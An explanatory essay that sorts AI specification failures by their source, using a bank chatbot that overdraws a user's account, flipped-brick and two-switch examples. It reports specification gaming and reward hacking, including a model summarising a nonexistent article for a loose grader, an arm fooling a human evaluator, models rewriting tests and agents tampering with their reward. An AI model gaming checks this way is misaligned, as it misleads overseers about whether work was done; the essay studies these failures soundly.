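# Why Stated Objectives Differ from Intended Ones: Classifying AI Specification Failures by Their Source

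## What a specification failure is, and how one symptom can have four sources

A specification failure occurs when an AI system does what someone told it to do but the result is not what that person wanted. That person, the writer of the objective, may be a developer who writes a scoring rule for a training run or a user who types a one-line request. The intended objective is what the writer wanted the system to bring about. The stated objective is what the writer gave the system, whether a mathematical function, a goal, an instruction in ordinary language or a scoring rule.

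People who collect specification failures mostly sort them by symptom, meaning what the system visibly did wrong, such as damaging something on the way or using a loophole. One can also sort them by source, the reason the writer's statement differed from the intention. There seem to be four sources: the writer believed something false about the agent, believed something false about the world, left out context that mattered, or said exactly what they wanted and later came to want something else. No single published work sets out this list. Its parts come from separate lines of research, and it remains a proposal to test against cases.

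Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a method in which a system (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function assigns a number to what the agent does in each situation. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing what to do in each situation. An optimal policy is one that collects the most reward on average over the long run, usually with later rewards counting slightly less than earlier ones. This definition does not include the designers' intentions, so if they want a certain result, they have to find a reward function whose optimal policy produces it. Since the result is often hard to measure, they tend to reward a proxy, which is something measurable that normally goes along with the result.

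### The flipped brick

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, wanted a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. The agent learned nothing from a reward of 1 for a finished stack and 0 for everything else, because an arm moving at random almost never stacks two bricks in the seven and a half seconds each attempt lasted. The researchers therefore added smaller rewards for progress, a technique called reward shaping. The agent could earn 0.125 for bringing its fingers to the brick, 0.25 for grasping it and 1 for the stack.

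The grasping reward used the brick's height as a proxy for grasping. The agent earned 0.25 when the brick was at least 3 cm above the table, which, according to a note in the list of rewards, is "only possible if the arm is holding the brick". In one of several mishaps while the team was designing these rewards, an agent flipped the brick over because the code calculated the grasping reward from the wrong point on the brick.

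Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) made the case famous in *Specification gaming*. The reward depended on the height of the red brick's bottom face. When the brick is upside down, that face is a full brick's height above the table, without any lifting. They say the reward applied while the arm was not touching the brick, which seems inconsistent with a reward for grasping. The original paper describes the episode in only part of a sentence, so the exact rule is hard to recover. They point out that a fuller specification would also have required the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue brick; it is easy to miss one of these conditions.

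Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". They attribute the fault to the task description rather than the learning algorithm. A better algorithm can even make matters worse, since it may find an intricate solution that a poorer one would have missed. It helps to distinguish gaming from specification failure because the reward function would have had the same flaw, unnoticed, if the arm had been too clumsy to flip the brick. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, accordingly judge a reward function by the policy the agent derives from it, and call the function misspecified when that policy fails to meet the user's expectations.

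Language models game specifications too. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something nobody intended. In one, the model had to work through a folder of tasks that included an empty file, and the prompt included a note that the grading code would check only loosely for an answer in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote a summary of an article that did not exist. Every frontier model in the study gamed the specification at least some of the time in most of the settings. "Reward hacking" often means the same thing as specification gaming, though some researchers reserve it for what happens during training.

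### When the statement is not at fault

A system can also go wrong even when the writer stated the objective correctly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, with a positive reward for each correct sphere and a negative one for each mistake. In training it was often accompanied by an expert bot that knew the order, and it learned to follow the bot. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed this bot too, still steering skilfully around obstacles but accumulating negative reward, even though it could observe the reward at every step. The reward function was correct, but the agent had learned to follow its partner because doing so in training had meant visiting the spheres in the right order.

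This is goal misgeneralisation, in which the objective was right but the system learned a different one. Shah and colleagues distinguish three objectives: the one the designers want, the one they use to build the system, and the one that best describes how the system behaves. Specification gaming involves a mismatch between the first two, while goal misgeneralisation involves a mismatch between the last two. All four sources concern whoever writes the objective, so they can explain only a mismatch between the first two.

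The two faults can occur together. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) illustrates misgeneralisation with a game in which the agent is rewarded for collecting a coin and nothing else, but learns to run to the end of the level because in training that amounted to the same thing. The paper adds that developers may state a goal imperfectly and then find that the system also generalises it badly. The faults can be hard to tell apart from outside. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, once gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suspect that its training contained few harmful questions, so that "give an informative answer" fitted the data as well as the intended goal did, but they leave the matter open. The people who rated its answers were told to put helpfulness above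 harmlessness and may have preferred such a reply, in which case the training signal itself was wrong and the episode is a specification failure.

In an execution failure, the statement was adequate but the system did not follow it. When Shah and colleagues turned the sphere agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. It had lost the ability to do the task, and rewording the reward would not have helped. The distinction is less clear for language models. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that explicitly telling a model not to exploit particular features of its environment made exploits much rarer but did not eliminate them. They count the remaining exploits as specification gaming. Classified by source, however, these are execution failures, because a statement that explicitly forbids an exploit is adequate on that point. Adding a sentence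 to the prompt can therefore change how the same behaviour is classified.

### One overdraft, four explanations

*Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) tests whether language models can uncover a user's hidden goals by asking questions. Its running example is a bank's chatbot. A user asks the chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule the payment for the end of the month on a credit card. The chatbot acts directly on the stated goal, emptying the current account at once and triggering overdraft fees that the user cannot cover. Sikes and Sreedharan mention that the user may have assumed the chatbot knew what they wanted, or may have forgotten to say it. Those are different mistakes, and two others could also explain the same outcome.

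Suppose it is the 26th of the month and a user's rent of £1,100 is due on the 1st. Their current account holds £900 because this month's salary, normally paid on the 25th, won't arrive until the 30th. The user types "pay my rent", and the agent transfers £1,100 immediately. This overdraws the account by £200, and the bank charges a fee. The cases that follow all have these same bank records and differ only in what the user had in mind.

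In one version of the case, the user knows that the salary is late but thinks the agent will schedule the payment for the due date and ask them before moving any money. If the agent had worked that way, the salary would have covered the rent. The user's false belief is about the agent, so the fix is to correct that belief, for instance by having the agent tell the user that it pays immediately. The bank could also change the agent to make the belief true. Reminding the user of their balance would achieve little, since they already know it.

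Or the user knows that the agent pays immediately from the current account, but wrongly thinks that the salary has arrived. This false belief is about the world, so explaining how the agent works wouldn't correct it. The agent can look up the fact the user lacks, so it should check the balance and report the shortfall before it pays.

A user might instead be right about the salary and have no particular beliefs about the agent, but always pay the rent by credit card and not think to mention it. The source of the failure is then omitted context. The user can fix this by writing the habit down as a standing instruction, or the agent can check past payments or ask which account to use. Omitted context can overlap with a false belief about the agent, as when a user doesn't mention the card because they wrongly assume the agent knows about it.

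Finally, imagine a user who knew the balance, the timing and the fee, and wanted to pay the rent that day to get it off their mind, even though it would overdraw the account. Two days later they wished they had kept the cash. They hadn't relied on any false facts or left anything unsaid. The stated objective matched the intended one on the 26th, so this is a specification failure only if one judges the payment by what the user wants afterwards. Better information wouldn't have changed the user's decision. They needed a way to reverse it, such as a payment they could recall until the due date.

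We can separate these cases with a counterfactual test, by asking whether the user would have typed something different if one belief, omission or preference had been different. A user who learned that the agent pays at once would have typed "pay my rent on the 1st". One who learned that the salary was late would have asked the agent to wait for it. The card payer would have named the card after a moment's thought. The user with second thoughts would have told the agent to wait if they had already wanted to keep the cash on the 26th. The overdraft itself is a poor guide to what the user would have typed, because a punctual salary would have prevented it in every case, while a mistake about the salary explains the instruction in only one.

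Suppose the bank treats only the symptom by making the agent refuse any payment that would overdraw the account. This works for the user who thought their salary had arrived. The user who expected a scheduled payment avoids the fee this month, but next month, if the salary arrives on time, the agent will again send the rent days earlier than they expect. The new rule hides the failure from the card payer, because once the account holds enough money, the agent takes the rent from the wrong place without causing an overdraft that would reveal the mistake. And a user who does want to pay today and accept the fee no longer can.

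That is a reason to look at sources, but not a conclusive one, because a different general safeguard does much better. Before paying, the agent could show the user one message with the date, the account and the resulting balance. This would probably have stopped the payment in every version of the example except the one where the user later changes their mind, and nobody would have needed to know which kind of user was typing.

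A confirmation message works better than a vaguer question because it shows the user a particular plan, which may reveal a false belief. In *Goal Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) imagine a household robot that is asked for a cup of tea and makes it with the nearest leaves, which are poor. They argue that asking the user "is that all you want?" is bound to fail, because what the user leaves out reflects what they believe about the task. For example, nobody would think to add that the tea should contain water.

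Sources are also hard to establish after a failure. The four users look the same in the bank's log, and designers seldom write down what they assumed was impossible, though Popov and colleagues did so alongside their grasping reward. Finding the source therefore takes work, which is worthwhile only if the answer changes how people repair the failure.

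## Existing classifications and what each one sorts by

Most published schemes sort specification failures by how a measure diverges from a goal or by the stage of development at which an error was introduced. Neither requires finding out what the writer was thinking, and an investigator can often work them out from the system itself. A few authors do consider the writer's reasons, and some of those reasons don't fit neatly into the four-way list.

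### Four ways a proxy can fail

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. Researchers now apply Goodhart's law to any proxy that stops tracking a goal when someone optimizes for it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

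The regressional effect occurs because a proxy is inexact. In their simplest model, M = G + noise, so a high score reflects some real quality and some luck. Suppose a company is choosing among many versions of a chatbot by user ratings. The true quality of the versions follows a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 10. Each rating equals the true quality plus a random error, which follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. Quality and error then contribute equally to the variance of the ratings, so on average half of any version's lead is luck:

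expected G = 50 + ½ × (M − 50)

A version rated 80 has an expected quality of 65. If the errors had a standard deviation of 20, they would account for four fifths of the variance, and its expected quality would be 56.

The company should still pick the version rated 80, because one rated 70 would be worse on average, but the version it picks will be worse than its rating suggests. This result depends on how the errors are distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the effect of heavy optimisation depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how often very large errors occur. If very large errors are common enough, the top scores go mostly to options with huge errors. Pushing the score higher can then be useless for the goal (what they call the weak form of Goodhart's law) or harmful to it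 (the strong form).

Extremal effects occur when optimisation leads to situations unlike those in which people observed the proxy tracking the goal. The proxy may always have been a simplification, like a straight line fitted to a curve that looks straight over a short range, or its relationship to the goal may change, as with a wind gauge that reads too low above the speeds it was built for. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal effects to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and adds that extremal effects are harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply.

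In a causal effect, someone intervenes in a way that changes the metric without advancing the goal. A teacher who alters grades raises the measured result without teaching the students anything. Adversarial effects involve another agent with its own goals. According to a story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money.

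The boundaries between these effects aren't always clear. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) illustrates the causal effect with answer length. Longer answers may be better on average because informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model (a model trained to predict human ratings) learns to score longer answers higher. Selecting by that score then produces longer answers that are no better. Manheim and Garrabrant, however, reserve "causal" for interventions. They classify selecting on a metric while ignoring a shared cause as a regressional or extremal effect.

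All four variants describe how the link between proxy and goal broke, but the writer's beliefs can differ within each one. The company might know about the noise, calculate the figure of 65 and choose the same chatbot anyway, or it might think the ratings were exact. Manheim and Garrabrant say that causal effects can come from a mistaken or missing understanding of the causes, or from a lack of foresight, but they don't divide the cases on that basis.

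### From the designer's wish to the system's behaviour

Another approach is to trace an objective from the designer's intention to the running system and identify where it changed. Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini took this approach in the first post on DeepMind's safety research blog (2018), which divided AI safety problems into specification, robustness and assurance. Within specification, they separated the ideal specification (what the designer wants), the design specification (what the designer states) and the revealed specification (what the system's behaviour suggests). These match the three objectives that Shah and colleagues distinguish.

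Krakovna and Kumar (2019), in *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law*, added two more levels and tried to match the gaps between levels to the Goodhart effects. The model specification comes after the ideal one and is the best approximation of the designer's wishes that the chosen formalism allows, such as the best possible reward function over a given set of situations. The implementation specification comes between the design and the behaviour and is the code that runs, including the code for the environment.

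| Gap | Problem it produces | Goodhart effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal to model | The formalism cannot fully express what the designer wants | Regressional |
| Model to design | Specification gaming and side effects | Extremal |
| Design to implementation | Tampering | Causal |
| Implementation to revealed | Robustness problems, such as unsafe exploration | No single effect |

Specification gaming and side effects share a row, but they differ mathematically. In specification gaming, an unintended behaviour earns more reward than the intended one. For example, developers wanted an agent to finish a boat race in the video game Coast Runners, and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. Following the course was only a local maximum of the reward. Small changes of route earned less, but circling and hitting the same targets repeatedly earned more. With a side effect, the intended behaviour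 earns the maximum reward, but so do many others. If the reward doesn't depend on whether a vase is broken, a robot scores just as well by knocking it over as by going round it.

Krakovna and Kumar use a simulated environment called Rocks & Diamonds as an example of tampering. The agent is supposed to deliver diamonds to a goal area, but it can also change the reward function so that rocks count, and so increase its reward without delivering more diamonds.

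They state several doubts about the mapping. They aren't sure that the model specification separates regressional from extremal effects, because a badly chosen formalism could differ systematically from what the designer wants and so cause extremal effects. Adversarial effects have no row, since an adversary could exploit any difference between the ideal and the implementation. They also moved mesa-optimisation, in which training produces a system that pursues its own objective, to the last gap. In a later review, Krakovna still endorsed the mapping, but the lack of discussion had made her think that connecting different maps of safety problems was less valuable than she had expected.

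The chain is good at separating a badly stated objective from a badly implemented one, but it does little to separate the users in the overdraft example. "Pay my rent" falls short of the ideal at the same point in the chain whether the user misjudged the agent, misjudged their balance or forgot to mention the credit card. For the user who later changed their mind, there was no gap on the 26th.

### Lists of causes

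Krakovna and colleagues' essay that made the flipped brick famous also reviews possible causes of specification gaming. It begins with badly designed shaping rewards, using the boat as an example. A shaping reward can change which policy is optimal unless it is "potential-based", meaning the designer gives each situation a score and bases the reward only on changes in that score. The agent then loses as much reward by leaving a good position as it gained by reaching it, so going in circles gains nothing, whereas the boat's targets gave it more reward on every lap.

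Another cause is an incomplete description of the outcome, as in the brick example. Learning the reward from human feedback avoids writing such a description, but the people giving the feedback can make mistakes. One agent that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover its hand between the object and the camera, which fooled the human evaluator into thinking it had succeeded. The reward model may also generalise poorly from correct feedback.

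Krakovna and colleagues also discuss wrong assumptions about the domain. A simulated robot meant to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, exploiting a flaw in the simulated physics. Similarly, the designers of a real traffic system might assume that its routing software has no bugs. They say such assumptions are often "details that simply never occurred to the designer".

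The last item on the list is tampering. An agent acting in the real world can affect its own task specification, though designers commonly assume it cannot. For example, a traffic system meant to satisfy its users might nudge them towards destinations that are easier to reach, and a very advanced system might take over the computer it runs on and set its own reward.

This list is closer to the designer's reasoning than the Goodhart variants are, but it mixes different kinds of cause. Shaping is a technique, a wrong assumption is something the designer believes, and tampering is something the agent does, so one case can fit several categories. The flipped brick involved a shaping reward, an incomplete description and an assumption about how the brick could get that high. The assumption seems the most likely reason Popov and colleagues wrote the reward as they did.

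*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) sorts misspecification more consistently, by the part of the development process that contains the mistake: the data, the training process, or the designer's requirements for situations outside the system's training. The paper considers systems that act only by producing text.

Kenton and colleagues' category of data includes rewards as well as text. A reward function may contain bugs or omit details the designer didn't think of. Text collected from the web contains biases and factual errors, and developers often use it anyway because collecting and auditing their own would be too expensive. Kenton and colleagues also expected text written by language models to end up in later training data, where it could make new models more confident in old mistakes.

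A training process can be wrong even if the data are fine. Suppose a designer wants an agent to ignore the possibility that someone will interrupt it. An agent trained with Q-learning, which estimates the value of the best available next action, learns to do this, but an agent trained with SARSA, which learns from the actions actually taken, doesn't. A designer could pick SARSA by accident. Kenton and colleagues would place the mistake in the training process whether the designer misunderstood SARSA or had never thought about interruptions. A classification by source would treat the misunderstanding as a false belief about the agent and the failure to consider interruptions as omitted context.

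The remaining category covers unfamiliar situations. Someone asked GPT-3, an early large language model, "Which colorless green ideas sleep furiously?", and it answered as though the question made sense. Designers often don't consider which odd situations a system will meet, and even those who do may struggle to define the ones it should handle. Kenton and colleagues discuss deception, manipulation and other harmful behaviour separately, as symptoms that can stem from any of these mistakes, but they still classify the causes by where in the pipeline they occur.

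More recent work on large models mostly continues in this direction. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) attribute reward hacking to training that compresses many human concerns into one score, so that very different outputs can earn the same reward. They sort hacks by what the model exploits. A model may pad its answers because length correlates with approval, invent reasoning to accompany a guessed answer, exploit the biases of the model that judges it, or rewrite the tests. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) instead sorts faulty rewards by how they differ from the true reward. Neither scheme requires explaining why a person chose that score.

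### The writer as someone who delegates

Economists have long studied what happens when one person (the principal) delegates work to another (the agent) whose interests or information differ. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, applies this to AI and argues that misalignment can arise when the system's objective differs from what the principal wants, or when the principal and the system have unequal information. Predictive policing is an example of a wrong objective. The stated aim is to reduce crime, but the models learn from arrests, which are a better measure of police activity than of crime. Heavily policed areas produce more arrests, so the model sends more police there.

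Unequal information can cause problems even when the objective is right. The principal may be unable to verify the results or observe how the system produces them. LaCroix also adapts the economists' term "adverse selection" to cases where, before delegating a task, the principal has incomplete or misleading information about the system's capabilities. This is close to a false belief about the agent, and it would fit the user who thought the bank's chatbot would schedule the rent. The user who thought their salary had arrived is harder to classify, because LaCroix defines the problem as lacking the knowledge to assess, verify or predict the system's behaviour, and this user predicted it correctly.

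LaCroix also classifies problems by whose interests count. A company could get exactly what it wanted from a system that harms the public. None of the four sources of specification failure covers this case, because the stated and intended objectives agree. It is a serious problem, but not a specification failure in the sense used here.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) draws on a related part of economics and does address why people write incomplete objectives. It compares reward functions to contracts. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but the parties probably don't intend delivery if a hurricane destroys the crop, or payment if the peas are rotten. Most of the reasons contracts leave such things out have parallels in AI. Designers can't think of every circumstance. They may decide that covering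 another one isn't worth the effort, or may want a reward that nobody yet knows how to implement. They may also release a system with a rough objective because they plan to improve it once they know more.

Apart from the failure to think of everything, these reasons involve no mistake. A designer who deliberately leaves out a detail because including it would take too many resources has no false belief and hasn't changed their mind. The detail counts as omitted context because it matters and is missing, but reminding the designer of it wouldn't change the objective. And if nobody knows how to implement the right reward, the designer would have stated the same objective whatever they had believed or remembered. The same is true of the company that knowingly relies on noisy ratings. So either omitted context has to be defined more broadly to cover compromises like these, or the four-way list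 leaves them out.

Mechergui and Sreedharan put the most weight on users' beliefs. They trace misspecified rewards to users' false beliefs about the agent and their limited ability to predict how it will act on a given reward function. One can occur without the other. For example, someone might know everything a robot can do and still fail to foresee the loophole it will find.

### What symptoms can do

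A strong argument for sorting by symptom is that other people can check the result. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) based its categories for 695 incidents on observable evidence instead of inferred intentions, and its coders reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.74 to 0.93. Kappa is 0 when coders agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. *CooperBench* (2026), a study of coding agents working together, used a stricter rule. It counted a failure as one of coordination only if the agents' conversation contained explicit evidence of it, and otherwise treated it as an ordinary coding failure. Human experts agreed with the automated labels in 48 of 50 cases.

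Annotators seem to find it harder to agree when they can't directly observe what they are judging. For *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), three experts labelled 50 records of AI agents attempting research tasks and reached a kappa of 0.85, but only after five rounds of revising the categories. They found it easier to judge a code file that contradicted the agent's report than a failure that required them to assess the agent's thinking. A writer's beliefs should be even harder to judge because they seldom leave any record.

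There is some evidence, however, that attribution isn't hopelessly subjective. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) reports slightly higher agreement on where to attribute a failure than on the type of failure. Agreement was 0.71 versus 0.65 for cases from the software platform GitHub, and 0.79 versus 0.72 for cases from published research. But attributing a failed workflow to something needn't involve anyone's beliefs.

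Investigators can also look for a cause without considering the writer. For *AgentRx* (2026), annotators searched each agent's record for the first failure from which the agent never recovered. This helps an engineer repair the agent, but in the overdraft example it would identify the same transfer for all four users. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) includes "cognitive errors" among its causes, but these are the agent's errors.

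Many remedies also work without an explanation of the writer's mistake. Krakovna and Kumar observe that the available solutions to gaming and side effects all involve taking the proxy less literally. One is quantilisation, in which the agent chooses at random from among the better options instead of always taking the one with the highest score. Another is to penalise the agent for its impact on its surroundings, which could save a vase whether the designer forgot it, didn't know it was there or thought the robot would go round it. When a rating is noisy, the company can test its chosen chatbot again with new users. If the new errors are independent of the old ones, the second rating will on average equal the chatbot's true quality of 65, whatever the company believed about the first.

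## A formal account of the four sources

Mechergui and Sreedharan describe mathematically how a writer turns the outcome they want into a reward function, and where this can go wrong. Their framework, Expectation Alignment, treats a reward function as a way of communicating a task rather than as the task itself. Abel, Dabney and colleagues had already separated the task from the reward in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021). In their thought experiment, Alice decides what she wants Bob to do and then devises a reward to get him to do it. To choose the reward, she has to predict how Bob will respond, and her prediction may be wrong.

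### From expectations to a reward

The framework contains two descriptions of the same task. Each lists the possible situations (states), the actions available to the agent, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, the starting state, and a discount factor, which sets how much less later rewards count than earlier ones. The agent model describes the task as the agent faces it. The human model describes the task as the writer believes it is, so it may include actions the agent can't take or describe the results of actions incorrectly. For simplicity, Mechergui and Sreedharan assume that the two models have the same states and starting state.

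The writer also has an expectation set, which covers the outcomes they expect the agent to reach or avoid, including those they never mention. Each expectation picks out some states and limits how much of its time the agent should spend in them. The measure of time is called occupancy frequency. Imagine watching an agent indefinitely and recording the share of steps it spends in each state, with early steps counting more than late ones. If γ is the discount factor and Pₜ(s) is the probability that the agent is in state s after t steps, then

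x(s) = (1 − γ) × (P₀(s) + γP₁(s) + γ²P₂(s) + …)

Multiplying by 1 − γ makes the frequencies of all the states add up to 1. Suppose γ = 0.9 and an agent leaves its starting state after one step, then stays in a second state forever. Its occupancy frequency is 0.1 for the starting state and 0.9 for the second.

A frequency of 0 means that the person expects the agent never to enter a state, and a frequency above 0 means that they expect it to get there at some point. A higher threshold could express the wish that a robot spend most of its time at its charging station. Mechergui and Sreedharan chose this measure because it can represent a wide range of expectations, and because one can calculate a policy's total reward from the same kind of frequencies. They don't assume that people think in these terms.

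The writer doesn't hand over the expectation set itself, since it can be enormous, while a reward function may fit in a few lines of code. The set also contains things the writer thinks couldn't happen, such as the robot jumping onto the table, and so wouldn't think to forbid.

Given the human model and a reward function, the planning function returns the policies that the writer thinks the agent might follow. A reward function is "human-sufficient" if every one of those policies meets every expectation in the human model, so the writer would be happy to use it. A human-sufficient reward function is misspecified if at least one optimal policy in the agent model breaks at least one expectation.

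One bad optimal policy is enough to make a reward misspecified, even if the agent follows a good one. A robot might earn the same reward whether it knocks over a vase or goes around it. It may always go around the vase, but if its owner approved the reward because they expected the robot to do so, the reward is still misspecified.

### The two switches

Mechergui and Sreedharan illustrate this with a robot that can press one of two switches. One switch takes it to a safe state and the other to an unsafe state, and it can no longer act after reaching either. A human supervisor wants the robot to end up safe but thinks the left switch leads to safety, when the right one does.

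The expectation set has two members, which require the safe state to have a frequency above 0 and the unsafe state to have a frequency of 0. With γ = 0.9, pressing left in the human model gives the safe state a frequency of 0.9 and the unsafe state a frequency of 0. In the agent model, pressing left gives the safe state a frequency of 0 and the unsafe state a frequency of 0.9.

Suppose the supervisor offers a reward of 1 for pressing left and 0 for pressing right. They predict that the robot will press left and reach the safe state, so the reward is human-sufficient. The robot presses left but ends up in the unsafe state. Because the robot acts only once, if rewards attach to actions, the supervisor could have improved on this reward only by changing which press earns more.

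| Reward | What the supervisor expects | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Left earns more | It presses left and ends up safe | It presses left and ends up unsafe |
| Right earns more | It presses right and ends up unsafe | It presses right and ends up safe |
| Both earn the same | It may press either | It may press either |

The supervisor would accept a higher reward for pressing left, which leads to the unsafe state, and reject a higher reward for pressing right, which works. They would accept equal rewards only if they thought the robot would break the tie by pressing left. Even then, the reward is misspecified, because pressing left is an optimal policy in the agent model and leads to the unsafe state. No reward is therefore both acceptable to the supervisor and free of misspecification. This proves Mechergui and Sreedharan's Theorem 1, which states that no such reward exists for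 some combinations of human model, agent model and expectation set.

The robot can reach the safe state, and a reward for pressing right would get it there. The supervisor would think this reward was wrong, but will accept it once somebody tells them which switch is which. The theorem covers only what a mistaken writer will agree to, so it doesn't determine what a better-informed one could do.

### Whether there is a true reward to recover

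Many remedies for misspecification, such as inverse reward design, try to infer a "true" reward from the stated one. Mechergui and Sreedharan argue that this makes no sense in cases like the two switches. For the supervisor, the reward for pressing left is already the true one, since it produces exactly the wanted behaviour in the human model. But the expectations are the same in both models, so Mechergui and Sreedharan want the agent to look for an "expectation-aligned" policy, one that meets all the writer's expectations in the agent model, or to recognise that it can't find one. Here that means pressing right, although a supervisor watching the robot would think it had made a mistake.

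The argument depends on attaching the reward to the presses. If the supervisor could instead reward the robot for every step it spent in the safe state, the robot would press right when the supervisor expected it to press left, but it would still end up where the supervisor wanted. That reward is correct in both models. Mechergui and Sreedharan attach rewards to states in their own experiments.

Abel and colleagues give the reverse of this example. An agent moves between two places, A and B. In one environment, action 1 keeps it where it is and action 2 takes it to the other place. A second environment swaps these effects. Alice wants the agent to take action 1 in A and action 2 in B, wherever that leads. In the first environment, an agent that does this settles in A, so a reward of 1 for being in A and −1 for being in B produces the behaviour she wants. In the second, it settles in B, so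 the rewards must be swapped. No single reward for being in a place works in both environments, although a reward for taking the desired action in each place would.

A reward can therefore fail when it is given for actions but the writer cares about results, or the other way round. Whether there is a true reward to recover depends on whether the writer can directly reward what they care about, and often they can't because the result is hard to measure. People also confuse means with ends. According to *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), human choices reflect both what people ultimately want and what they value only as a step towards it, and in a constructed example even slight confusion between them makes a standard reward-learning method go badly wrong. The supervisor's reward for the left switch is a reward for such a step, since nobody wants a switch pressed for its own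 sake.

Expectations seem a better target than rewards in such cases, but when an agent can't meet them all, the set of expectations doesn't specify which to give up. A reward function determines how much reward the agent loses for each one it fails to meet.

### Where the four sources fit

Mechergui and Sreedharan put the writer's beliefs about the agent and the world into a single human model, and they don't sort misspecified rewards into four sources. The placement of the four sources below extends their framework.

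A false belief about the agent appears in the list of available actions or in the planning function. In Mechergui and Sreedharan's earlier tea-making example, the user tells the robot to climb a ladder to fetch the good leaves, unaware that it can't climb, so the error is in the list of available actions. The bank user who thought the agent would wait until the rent was due was wrong about how it chooses, which is an error in the planning function.

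False beliefs about the world appear in the transition probabilities or the starting state. Confusing the switches is an error about transitions. The bank user who thought their salary had arrived was wrong about the starting state. The Expectation Alignment framework assumes the two models share a starting state, but the tea-making paper gives the human model its own, so this assumption is easy to drop.

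Omitted context is an expectation that the writer left out of the reward. The bank user who forgot to mention their credit card didn't know which account the agent would use. Some of the policies they thought possible would have broken one of their expectations, so their instruction wasn't human-sufficient. Mechergui and Sreedharan define misspecification only for human-sufficient rewards, so their definition excludes plain forgetting. One way to include it is to separate the full expectation set from the part the writer had in mind when writing, and to require a reward to be human-sufficient only for that part. The original definition already covers omissions that rest on a false belief, as when a writer doesn't mention something because they think it is inevitable. Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025) formalise this case in *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*.

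The expectation set needs a date to represent preference change. The payment met the bank user's expectation set dated the 26th but violated the one dated the 28th, because the user had second thoughts, although neither model of the task had changed.

### The counterfactual test as a procedure

Before looking for a source, an investigator should check that the objective was at fault. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns against blaming the objective automatically, because a failure may come from specification, learning, execution or an interaction between them. In the terms used here, the investigator asks whether an optimal policy for the stated objective breaks an expectation that the writer held when writing it or holds now. If no optimal policy does, the stated objective was adequate and the four sources don't apply.

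If the statement was at fault, the investigator reconstructs what the writer believed, had in mind and wanted at the time, and then changes one thing while leaving the rest as it was:

1. For a false belief about the agent, imagine telling the writer what the agent can do and how it chooses, and ask whether they would have stated a different objective.
2. For a false belief about the world, correct only what they believed about the starting situation and the effects of actions, and ask the same question.
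3. For omitted context, give them no new facts. Bring the neglected matter to their attention and ask whether they would have added it.
4. For preference change, leave their beliefs and attention alone, give them their later preferences at the earlier date, and ask whether the statement would have been different.

The investigator mustn't simply reveal the outcome, because any writer who was surprised by it would have stated a different objective if they had foreseen it, whichever source was responsible.

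*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) automates a similar procedure for explaining robots' plans. In its example, a mobile robot called Fetch has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before moving, or it may topple over. A person who doesn't know this expects it to pick up a block, move and put the block down, and wonders why it tucks in its arm first. The person doesn't know three things: that moving requires a tucked arm, that moving requires a lowered torso, and that tucking the arm also lowers the torso. The algorithm searches for the smallest set of corrections that makes the robot's plan the best one in the person's model. Here, it is enough to tell the person that moving requires a tucked arm.

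The person's other two beliefs are also false, but we don't need to correct them to explain the plan. Similarly, a writer may hold many false beliefs, but one counts as a source of a specification failure only if correcting it would have changed the stated objective.

However, changing one thing at a time can miss a source. A bank user might falsely believe both that the agent will wait until the 1st to pay the rent and that their salary has already arrived. If they learn only that the agent pays at once, they still type "pay my rent" because they think the account holds enough money. If they learn only that the salary is late, they type the same thing because they think the agent will wait for it. They would change the instruction only if they learned both facts, even though the overdraft would not have happened if either belief had been true.

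*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) addresses a similar problem in defining intention. It describes a woman who gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and who wouldn't give for any one of these reasons alone. Its definition requires a set of outcomes that together account for a choice, with no smaller part of the set being enough. The counterfactual test needs the same rule. If no single change would have altered the statement, the investigator should try pairs, then larger groups, and name every source in the smallest group that would have altered it. By this rule, the bank user's failure has two sources, one about the agent and one about the world.

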